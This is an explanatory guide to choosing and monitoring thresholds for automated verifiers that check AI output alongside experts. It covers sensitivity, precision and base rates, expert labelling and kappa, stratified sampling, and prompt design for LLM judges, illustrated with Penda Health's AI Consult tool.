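# Setting and monitoring thresholds for automated verifiers that work alongside experts

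## What an automated verifier reports and what a threshold decides

An automated verifier is software that checks a statement, a document or a decision and reports whether it seems right. It may look up a cited case in a legal database, compare a sentence in a clinical note with the patient's record, or check a chatbot's answer against a company's leave policy. Because verifiers make mistakes, they often work alongside an expert. The verifier passes some items and flags others for the expert to review, and a threshold separates the two groups. Whoever sets the threshold needs some knowledge of what the verifier's output does and does not mean.

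Suppose a paralegal is checking a brief that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644, for the right to same-sex marriage. She submits the sentence to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, which searches CourtListener, a database of about 18 million citations. The service returns the citation, its position in the sentence, the matching case, and the status code 200, meaning "found". If she submits 1 U.S. 200 instead, the code is 404, "not found", and she can search elsewhere, ask the brief's author, or strike the citation. A 200 means only that the service matched the citation to one in its database. The record doesn't show whether *Obergefell* supports the sentence, though she may be tempted to move on without checking.

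### Four kinds of verifier

A **database lookup** like this one checks only whether the database holds a given case, drug or article, and a "no" can have several causes. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial tool that relies on CourtListener. The tool caught the reviewer's made-up citations, but it also marked real cases as invalid, some because they had only a citation from Westlaw, a commercial database, and others because the brief abbreviated the case name differently. It gave the Westlaw cases the same message as the made-up ones. Free Law Project's service identifies citations beyond the 250th in a request but doesn't look them up, and it gives them their own code. A program that treats every code except 200 as an error would flag all of them.

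We can measure how much weight a missing record deserves. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested verifiers on genuine and false references in scientific papers. Flagging a reference when any one of three databases lacked its title caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging only when all three lacked the title reduced wrongly flagged references to 5% of the genuine ones, but caught only 25% of the false ones, because many false references attach wrong details to a real title.

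A verifier's "yes" covers only the errors it can check for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sort bad legal citations into five types. A lookup can detect two of them, nonexistent cases and case names that don't match their citations. Detecting the other three, wrong page references, misquotations and misdescribed holdings, requires the text of the opinion.

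A **trained classifier** does compare a claim with a source, and it produces a number for how well the source supports the claim. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) uses two existing language models to score whether one passage follows from another or contradicts it. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, combines these scores with simple measures such as word overlap and length to estimate the probability that the text is unsupported. That probability is an error score, so a higher value means the text is more suspicious.

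Many commercial scores run in the opposite direction, and not all of them are probabilities. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a support score from 0 to 1. When the source is two short texts about the film *Titanic*, an answer saying that James Cameron directed it and that it came out in 1997 scores 0.99. If the answer's second sentence instead says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, the score drops to 0.54. Google Cloud describes the score as a loose approximation of the fraction of claims that the source supports, so 0.54 does not mean a 54% chance that the answer is right. Here one of the two claims fails (Winslet was in the film, but the service gives no credit for a partly supported sentence). A claim copied faithfully from a mistaken source will still score well, because the score measures support and not truth. The scoring is also imperfect. *GauntletScore*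 (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) puts the best published checkers at about 79 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for this task.

A **prompted language model** gets instructions in ordinary language and returns a verdict in the form they specify. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) gives the model four labels to choose from: supported, partial, contradicted and unsupported. The prompt printed in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calls for a number between 0 and 1, with reasons and the supporting passage. Labels still need a threshold, because somebody has to decide whether "partial" counts as a flag.

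This flexibility makes verdicts less consistent. Rerunning the four-label prompt on the same requests changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts. Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of one prompt on four models, and the wording alone made a difference of 10 to 37 percentage points in the share of genuine references that a model wrongly flagged.

The last kind is a **checker that translates text into formal logic** and tests the translation against written rules. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave after a year's service. The checker returns VALID for an answer that grants leave to someone with 18 months of service, and INVALID for one that grants it after three months. If the policy also requires a form and the answer leaves it out, the result is SATISFIABLE, which means the answer could be right but is incomplete.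 IMPOSSIBLE points to a contradiction in the rules or in the question, and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the software could not identify a single reading of the text.

VALID is the strongest result any verifier could give, but it applies only to the parts of the text that the software managed to translate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

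### One table and its measures

Because their outputs differ so much, verifiers can be compared only by having experts establish which items are wrong and checking the flags against those findings. In the invented example used here, an organisation produces 10,000 AI-drafted statements a month, 500 of them are wrong, and a verifier gives every statement an error score. With a low threshold, the month's results look like this.

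| Low threshold (invented example) | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,900 | 2,350 |
| Passed | 50 | 7,600 | 7,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of wrong items that the verifier flags: 450 / 500 = 0.90.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct items that it passes: 7,600 / 9,500 = 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the false-positive rate.
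- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact wrong: 450 / 2,350, or 19%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are wrong before any checking: 500 / 10,000, or 5%.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. This verifier catches 90% of the errors, but 81% of its flags are false alarms.

Raising the threshold means a statement must look more suspicious before the verifier flags it. In the invented example, sensitivity falls to 0.70 and specificity rises to 0.97. The verifier now flags 350 of the wrong statements and 285 of the correct ones, 635 in all, so precision rises to 55%. The expert reads about a quarter as many flags, but 150 errors go through unmarked instead of 50. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check.

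Accuracy, the share of all items that the verifier gets right, is a poor guide to that choice because, when errors are rare, it depends mostly on how the verifier handles correct items. A verifier that passed all 10,000 statements would get 9,500 right and score 95%. The low threshold scores only 80.5%, although it catches 450 errors, and the high threshold scores 95.65%, barely better than passing everything. Sensitivity alone can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an unhelpful verifier look good. Kim and colleagues found that some small language models flagged more than 95% of all references, which guarantees a high catch rate but doesn't help a reviewer tell which references are wrong.

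It is also tempting to read the verifier's flag rate as the error rate. At the low threshold it flags 23.5% of statements when only 5% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the same bias for language models that grade answers. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones makes a system look better than it is when fewer than 75% of its answers are correct, and worse when more are. (That paper treats a correct answer as the thing to detect, so its "sensitivity" is what is here called specificity, and the reverse. It pays to check which convention a vendor or a paper follows.) If both measures are known, simple algebra recovers the true error rate:

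error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented example, this gives (0.235 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%, which is the correct value.

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the statements scored 0.2 turn out to be wrong. The table alone can't establish this because it records only whether statements were flagged or passed, not their scores. But if the scores are calibrated, the average error score of the 2,350 flagged statements should be about 0.19, the same as the precision.

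A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a verifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kim and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as excellent and values above 0.2 as unreliable. A verifier can raise few false alarms and still produce scores that should not be read as probabilities. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references but had a calibration error of 0.297, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 16% and had a calibration error of 0.041.

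### The same verifier at a different base rate

Suppose, still in the invented example, that the drafting tool improves so that only 1% of statements are wrong, while the verifier and the high threshold stay the same. The verifier now flags 70 of the 100 wrong statements and 297 (3%) of the 9,900 correct ones, so precision falls to 70 / 367, or 19%. Because the drafts improved, a reviewer who used to find a real error in every second flag now finds one in about every five.

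| Share of statements wrong (invented example) | Low threshold: flags | Low threshold: precision | High threshold: flags | High threshold: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,070 | 4% | 367 | 19% |
| 5% | 2,350 | 19% | 635 | 55% |
| 20% | 3,400 | 53% | 1,640 | 85% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

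At a base rate of 5%, the odds that a statement is wrong are 1 to 19 before checking. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 4.5 at the low threshold and about 23 at the high one. This multiplier depends on the verifier and its threshold. Changing the threshold does not affect the starting odds, which depend on the work under review.

Medicine has long dealt with this in diagnostic testing. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with the same sensitivity and specificity as the low threshold above. The test's precision is 82% when half the people tested have the condition and 19% when 5% do.

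For AI verifiers, the effect matters most when someone applies a benchmark result to live work. Slightly more than half of the references in Kim and colleagues' main test set are false. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of those and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones, giving a precision of about 87% on the benchmark. If only 2% of references were false, which the researchers consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference, the same two rates would give a precision of 10.7%. Their simplest verifier, which only checks whether a reference's digital identifier resolves, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its precision at the 2% base rate was no better, at 9.4%, because it caught only 22% of the false references.

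The base rate is often a guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about their 2%, because the published audits count affected papers, while the calculation needs the share of affected references. For legal drafting, Liu and colleagues measured the rate directly. They gave ChatGPT models about 100 drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations, close to the 5% in the invented example. A court or a law firm would see a different rate, since some lawyers check their citations before filing.

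All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that they can shift with the population tested. For language models, that exception may matter more than the rule. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in Kim and colleagues' main test set and 76% in a set of papers published after the model's training data ended. It is safe to assume that a verifier's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged only if the items are still of the same kind.

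### Two thresholds that share a name

The threshold in the running example applies to the error score and decides which items to flag. Many products also have a confidence threshold, which decides whether the verifier's verdict that an item is good or bad can be accepted without expert review.

AWS sells both a grounding checker and a logic checker. The grounding checker, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, scores how well a source supports an answer. With a threshold of 0.7, it blocks every answer that scores lower. Because a high score means "safe", this is equivalent to flagging error scores above 0.3. In the logic checker, several language models translate the text independently, and the threshold sets what share of them must agree before the software gives a definite result. Even if all the models agree on what an answer means, the result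 can be INVALID because that meaning breaks the rules.

The instruction "raise the threshold" is therefore risky unless it names the threshold. Raising a threshold on an error score produces fewer flags. Raising AWS's grounding threshold blocks more answers, because the scale is reversed. Raising a confidence threshold sends more items to an expert, including correct ones that are hard to read.

Goswami and Kurra apply both kinds of threshold to one score. They flag any summary that scores 0.377 or higher. If their scores are calibrated, a summary scored 0.40 is more likely sound than not, but the verifier still flags it because the threshold reflects a chosen balance between catching errors and raising false alarms. Separately, they let the classifier abstain on the roughly 10% of cases where it is least confident, which raises precision on the rest from 71% to 80%. In a working system,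 the abstentions go to an expert.

How a verifier's undecided cases are counted can change its reported performance more than any adjustment to the score. Kim and colleagues' own rule-based checker reaches a verdict on 86% of references, and among those it catches 99% of the false ones. If the undecided references count as passes, its sensitivity over the whole set is 82%. If they count as flags, sensitivity returns to 99%, but the share of genuine references wrongly flagged rises from about 5% to 14%.

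## Building a set of cases labelled by experts

Measuring a verifier requires a reference set, a collection of cases that experts have labelled. Any mistake in the labels affects every threshold chosen using them.

### What counts as an error

If a misspelled ward name and a dose ten times too high both count simply as errors in a discharge note, a verifier can reach high sensitivity by catching spelling mistakes. The definition of an error should therefore depend on what would happen if nobody noticed it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to flaws in tests of AI agents. Reviewers graded records of test runs from 0 to 3, where 1 meant inconclusive signs of a flaw, 2 meant a clear flaw that did not seem to affect the test's validity, and 3 meant a flaw that affected whether agents passed.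 An organisation can write a similar scale for its own work and decide which grades count as wrong. If it records the grades, it can change that decision later without asking the experts to grade the cases again.

The experts also need to know whether they are labelling a single claim, one turn of a conversation or a whole document. This choice changes the base rate of errors. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, 64% of documents with 20 claims contain at least one. Single claims are easier to judge, and labelling them shows where the errors are. But an omission doesn't belong to any claim, so the experts need a separate way to record it.

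In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) compared two units of labelling on 150 questions about contracts. Two legal experts scored whole answers on a five-point scale, and also labelled the separate assertions that software had split each answer into. Their agreement on correctness was 0.88 for assertions and 0.77 for whole answers. Their agreement on relevance was almost the same for both (0.54 and 0.53), presumably because the experts had different ideas of what mattered. The scale changed along with the unit, so the smaller unit may not explain all of the gain in agreement on correctness.

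### Labelling, settling disputes and holding cases back

Written instructions should define each label and give a clear example and a borderline one. For a chatbot that answers questions about parental leave, they should specify whether to label an answer wrong if it gets the entitlement right but leaves out a required form. It helps to have the experts label a small batch first, and then to rewrite any instructions they interpreted differently from one another.

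At least two experts should label each case independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used expert sheets that omitted both the automated judge's label and the name of the model that had written the answer. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, however, reviewers could see the verifier's output. This inflates agreement with the verifier, but the verifier also found some flaws that reviewers could hardly have found unaided. An organisation can avoid the inflation and still benefit from the verifier's findings by collecting blind labels first and showing the experts the verifier's evidence afterwards.

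The team building the set should measure agreement between experts on their original labels, before anyone discusses them. The experts can then review each disputed case together, first checking whether one of them lacked a document or read the instructions differently. A third expert can decide the cases that remain unresolved, but if the profession itself is divided on the question, a third opinion is only one more vote and the case should be labelled "disputed".

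Some cases must stay unused until the prompt and threshold are final. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labelled cases to improve a judge's prompt and kept 108 for checking it. All statements from one document, patient or client should go in the same set, or the final test will contain near-copies of cases used to improve the prompt. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the final results needs new cases for the next test.

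### Cohen's kappa

Two experts who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we'd expect if each expert used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

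One example is *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether language models can back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Two annotators judged how well each of 70 quotations supported its claim.

| Annotator 1 (rows), annotator 2 (columns) | Fully | Partially | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 33 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Partially | 2 | 25 | 1 | 28 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
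| Total | 36 | 27 | 7 | 70 |

They agreed on 33 + 25 + 6 = 64 of the 70 pairs, or 0.914. Chance agreement is (34 × 36 + 28 × 27 + 8 × 7) / 70² = 0.416, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 0.85.

Kappa is harder to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose, in the invented example, that two experts label 200 statements. Each calls 10 of them wrong, but only 6 of these are the same statements. The experts agree on 192 of the 200 labels, or 96%, yet kappa is 0.58. If each had called 100 statements wrong and they had still disagreed on 8, kappa would be 0.92. The gap between agreement and kappa was larger in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases. Three annotators judged whether steps of legal reasoning were present. They agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.14.

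Labels can therefore be good despite a low kappa, or bad despite high raw agreement. It's best to report both measures, along with how much the experts overlap on errors. In the invented example, at least one expert called 14 statements wrong but both did so for only 6, which is a concern for measuring sensitivity.

### Where experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the largest recent measurement of expert disagreement, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

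This disagreement limits how closely a verifier can agree with experts. If two physicians split on a yes-or-no question, any verdict agrees with exactly one of them. Even an ideal verifier would therefore average at most 100% − 22.5% / 2, or about 89%, agreement with the individual physicians (nearly all of these cases had two). A verifier that agreed with them as often as they agreed with each other would score 77.5%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between automated judges and experts across ten studies. Without knowing how closely the experts agreed with each other on the same cases, it's hard to tell whether 0.78 is near the maximum or well below it.

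The ceiling also varies within a field. Physicians who marked answers for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed on 80% to 89% of them, depending on which model wrote them, with average kappas from 0.56 to 0.66. For chest X-rays, *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compared individual radiologists with the majority and found a kappa of 0.81 for hiatal hernia but 0.48 for airspace opacity. Those radiologists were correcting labels that a language model had suggested, which may have raised their agreement. Teams building a reference set with several kinds of error should report agreement for each kind.

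Some disagreement between labellers is avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was also 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests giving labellers the full record before looking for better labellers, especially as differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. But the gain would be limited, because these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

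Cases that experts still disagree on belong in the reference set under their own label. The verifier's main results can then use only the settled cases, while two further calculations include the disputed ones, first counting them all as wrong and then all as correct. If the preferred threshold differs between these two calculations, the organisation has to decide how to handle disputed cases, since more labelling won't settle the question.

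### How many cases to label

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of wrong items in the set, and the total matters much less. For n wrong items and a sensitivity of s, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

The table applies this to the invented example, with its 5% base rate and the high threshold's sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.97.

| Random cases labelled (invented example) | Wrong items expected | Margin on sensitivity | Margin on specificity |
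|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | ±20 points | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±13 points | ±1.1 points |
| 4,000 | 200 | ±6 points | ±0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | ±4 points | ±0.3 points |

With 1,000 random cases, a measured sensitivity of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. Holding back half the cases for the final test widens the margin of error in that test from 13 points to about 18 points either way. Errors from the same document also provide less information than the same number from separate documents, so the true margins may be even wider.

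Finding no errors is also evidence of a low error rate, but the evidence is weaker if the labellers miss some errors. Mohl and colleagues calculated that if reviewers catch 80% of flaws, finding none in about 75 records is enough to rule out a flaw rate above 5%.

### Finding more errors with the same labels

If experts label 4,000 cases to find 200 errors, they spend most of their time on correct items. They can instead label more cases from the groups where errors are likely, then weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. In the invented example, the two thresholds divide a month's statements into three bands, and the experts label 1,000 statements across them.

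| Error score (invented example) | Statements | Wrong | Labelled | Errors found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the high threshold | 635 | 350 | 200 | 110 | 3.2 |
| Between the thresholds | 1,715 | 100 | 400 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Below the low threshold | 7,650 | 50 | 400 | 2.6 | 19.1 |

The weight is the number of statements in a band divided by the number labelled. Without weights, the high threshold seems to catch 110 of about 136 errors, or 81%. With them, the estimate returns to 350 out of 500, or 70%. The margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 13 for 1,000 random cases. The improvement isn't larger because each error found in the lowest band stands for 19, so finding one more would lower the estimated sensitivity by nearly three points. It would therefore be a mistake to save labels by skipping items that the verifier scores as safe, either here or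 when sampling passed items in live use.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule for weighting an item, which is to divide its natural probability of appearing by its probability under the sampling plan. Errors collected from complaints or written on purpose have no such probability. Enguehard and colleagues added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand because their models made so few mistakes. Mohl and colleagues also planted flaws, but used them only for development and left them out of the reported results.

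Planted errors can still contribute to an overall estimate if a random sample shows how common each type is. Suppose 60% of real errors are wrong dates, of which the verifier catches 90%, and the other 40% are misread conditions, of which it catches 40%. Its sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Without this weighting, a planted set with nine wrong dates for every misread condition would give 0.85. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, which is difficult to check.

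Recent research on choosing cases mostly favours simple methods. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, grouped items by automatic score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and weighted the results. Further statistical correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that grouping worked even though the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated. With 200 labels, estimates of a model's accuracy were typically off by 2.5 points under proportional sampling and 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels.

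Both papers estimate an average, such as the base rate, so their case for proportional sampling may not apply to measuring sensitivity when errors are rare. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, instead studies a measure of agreement between judge and experts, and reports up to 41% better precision than with random sampling.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether it takes fewer labels to measure a judge's error rates and then correct its verdicts, as in the formula for the true error rate given earlier, than to check random answers directly. Even under idealised conditions, it did so in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge. An organisation that only wants its base rate should usually have experts check a random sample of the work directly.

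The cases should come from the system whose work the verifier will check, so a new drafting tool needs new labelled cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. In that subject, applying the sensitivity and specificity measured on one model to both could make the more accurate model look worse.

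### When the label is wrong

When errors are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort a verifier's measured sensitivity. Suppose the experts in the invented example find all 500 wrong statements but also mark 95 of the 9,500 correct ones (1%) as wrong. The verifier rightly passes nearly all of those 95, so its sensitivity at the high threshold appears to be 59% instead of 70%.

For this reason, when the verifier and a label disagree, it is worth rechecking both. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used language models to recompute the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations, and concluded that at least 27% of its 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or had no computable answer. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either answer. They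 agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The original labels came largely from an older language model, so these results are weak evidence of how often experts err. There is much less evidence that such disagreements reveal errors in human labels. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a simple rule that flagged confident diagnoses made without enough evidence. One of the three flags it raised on a small set of fictional cases was a failure that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

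Rereading only the cases where label and verdict disagree biases the verifier's score upward, because each corrected label can only improve the score, and mistakes that the expert and the verifier share stay hidden. The experts should also reread a random sample of the cases where label and verdict agree, mixed in with the others so that they can't tell which is which.

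## Writing and choosing the verifier's prompt

A classifier's threshold is a number that anyone can adjust without changing the classifier, but a prompted language model that returns a label has no such number. How readily it flags something as an error depends largely on how its prompt describes errors, so whoever writes the prompt also sets the threshold.

### A threshold written in words

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. When a clinician finishes a section of the record and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. The main account of the tool is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom,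 Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI-funded study that found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors.

Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains theirs. The prompt therefore contains two thresholds, one between green and yellow and one between yellow and red, and the second determines how often the tool interrupts the clinician.

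Korom and colleagues call setting these thresholds "primarily a prompt engineering problem", and Penda's team adjusted the prompt to make red alerts more likely for some omissions and less likely for others. They added example cases to make missing vital signs red, because clinicians can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. In early testing, the tool also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to want, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, and clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often, so the team relaxed the rule. The published prompt reserves red for serious omissions, such as no abdominal examination in a possible appendicitis, and excludes tangential ones, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

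Both changes recorded a clinical decision about which omissions justify an interruption. Adjusting a single numerical threshold couldn't have implemented that decision, because it would have made the tool stricter or more lenient about both vital signs and histories at once.

### The parts of a prompt

The table shows the parts of a verifier prompt, with invented wording for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about parental leave.

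| Part | Wording (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the policy below support everything in this answer? |
| Error categories | Wrong length of leave; wrong deadline; missing condition or form |
| Severity definitions | Red: an employee who relied on the answer could lose leave or pay. Yellow: the answer is incomplete, but the employee would find out in time. Green: neither |
| Source text | The employee's question and the policy in force that day |
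| Required evidence | Before the verdict, quote the policy sentence that decides it |
| Borderline example | An answer with the right number of weeks that omits the form is yellow |
| "Cannot tell" | If part of the policy is missing, answer "cannot tell" and name the part |

The evidence is strongest for the question and the error categories. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in security reports on 12 synthetic cloud systems and had Claude models check each report against a list of yes/no questions. A report passed only if every answer was yes. With six handwritten questions per system, the verifier passed 96% of correct reports and caught every flawed one. With 12 questions written by a language model, it still caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of correct ones. Nearly all the questions that correct reports failed required something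 the reports didn't have to contain, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Presenting the same questions as a paragraph, or switching between three Claude models, changed the results by only a few percentage points.

Leaving the categories out has the opposite effect. When prompted only for an overall verdict, all three models passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that omitted a finding, because the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness. Increasing the number of relevant handwritten questions from two to four and then six raised sensitivity from 52% to 74% to 100%, with no loss of specificity.

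Generic questions can make a verifier reject many faithful answers. Asgari and colleagues tested a generic checklist on RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers and summaries that people had checked against their sources. When they lengthened the checklist from three questions to ten, specificity fell from 78% to 41%, while sensitivity rose by at most four points. More than half of the faithful answers failed one question, which ruled out any conclusion beyond what the source directly supported. Answering from several passages usually requires some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

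The rule for combining the answers also affects how many correct items pass. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of correct items, independently of the others, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct items pass all ten, even though no single question looks faulty. Allowing one failed question raised specificity on one model-written list from 6% to 69%. But a single failed question may be the only sign of a real error.

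Severity definitions work best when they describe consequences, as Penda's do. With bare numbers, each model has to interpret what a 3 or a 4 means. People who rate items also apply conventions they never write down. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language models on seven collections of texts that people had rated on ordered levels. All three models gave lower average ratings than people did on six of the seven collections, and the researchers suggest unstated rating conventions as a possible cause. It is worth telling the model what an ordinary, acceptable item looks like and which level it should get.

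The source text should include whatever an expert would need to know about the setting. Penda's prompt for clinical notes tells the model not to mark missing laboratory results as a fault, because they usually aren't available yet. Its treatment prompt states that Zefcolin, which sounds like a cephalosporin antibiotic, is a cough syrup. After clinicians gave feedback, the team stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't perform.

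Requiring evidence seems to change few verdicts. AI Consult's format has GPT-4o write the colour before the reason, so the written reason cannot influence the colour. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested the reverse order on another model by requiring evidence and a rationale before the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 275 of 299 conversations (92%), and the changes had no clear direction. Other models agreed with the original one in only 77% to 90% of cases, so the choice of model mattered more than the evidence requirement. A quoted passage is still useful to the expert, who can check it without searching the whole source.

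Adding borderline examples to the prompt helps some models but can make others better on some criteria and worse on others. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models. Agreement with the labels rose by 5 to 12 points for three of them. The fourth model's overall agreement barely changed, but it rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. These results are preliminary because there were only 44 test cases, but they are a good reason to check each error category separately after adding examples.

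Examples and definitions in a prompt can contradict each other. In AI Consult's prompt for vital signs, the severity definitions assign yellow to a breathing complaint with no recorded respiratory rate or oxygen level. A later rule assigns red to the same omission, and so does an example of a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing. Only testing the model on such cases would show which instruction it follows.

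AI Consult has no "cannot tell" answer, and the model must return exactly one colour. This is workable for checking notes, where missing information is itself a fault. A verifier that checks facts against a source needs a way to report that the source is incomplete, or it will have to guess. "Cannot tell" answers raise the same counting problem as other undecided cases. Rao and Callison-Burch offered "cannot assess" as an option and excluded those answers from their accuracy figures.

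### Revising a prompt with and without labels

Asking a language model to review the prompt for gaps and ambiguities can make the verifier worse. Asgari and colleagues tried this repeatedly. In one series, the reviewing model started from the handwritten questions and added requirements such as advice on fixing each problem, and specificity fell from 97% to 6%. In another, it deleted as vague a question about whether the report covered every other real weakness. The verifier had caught every omission that the list's author hadn't anticipated, but after the deletion it caught only between 8% and 25% of them. Across the experiments, the reviewing models deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had been the only question to catch some flawed item, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct one.

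Agreement between models doesn't reveal the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified a rubric (a written list of criteria) without seeing any labels, judges agreed more with each other but not more with people. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the models also agreed more with one another than with the human ratings on all seven collections.

Revising the prompt works better when it starts from labelled mistakes. Asgari and colleagues gave the reviewing model 36 labelled reports and the verifier's answer to every question, which showed which questions had failed correct reports. The model learned that advice on fixing problems was optional, and it added the question about other weaknesses that the later, unlabelled review deleted. A person can do the same by listing, for each question, the errors that only that question caught and the correct items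 that only that question failed.

### How far verdicts move when the meaning stays the same

Some of the difference between two prompts' results is noise. To separate the effect of wording from this noise, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran 25 models on each item twice with each of two wordings, then subtracted the disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between wordings. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

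Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18 points when models rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It lowered agreement by about 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After adjusting for similarity among models from the same vendor, only the first two drops were clearly larger than 2 points, which the researchers had set as the smallest drop of practical importance. These averages include only models that repeated their own answers at least 90% of the time on the task. Some models fell far short of that, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which repeated its coherence rating on only 67% of items.

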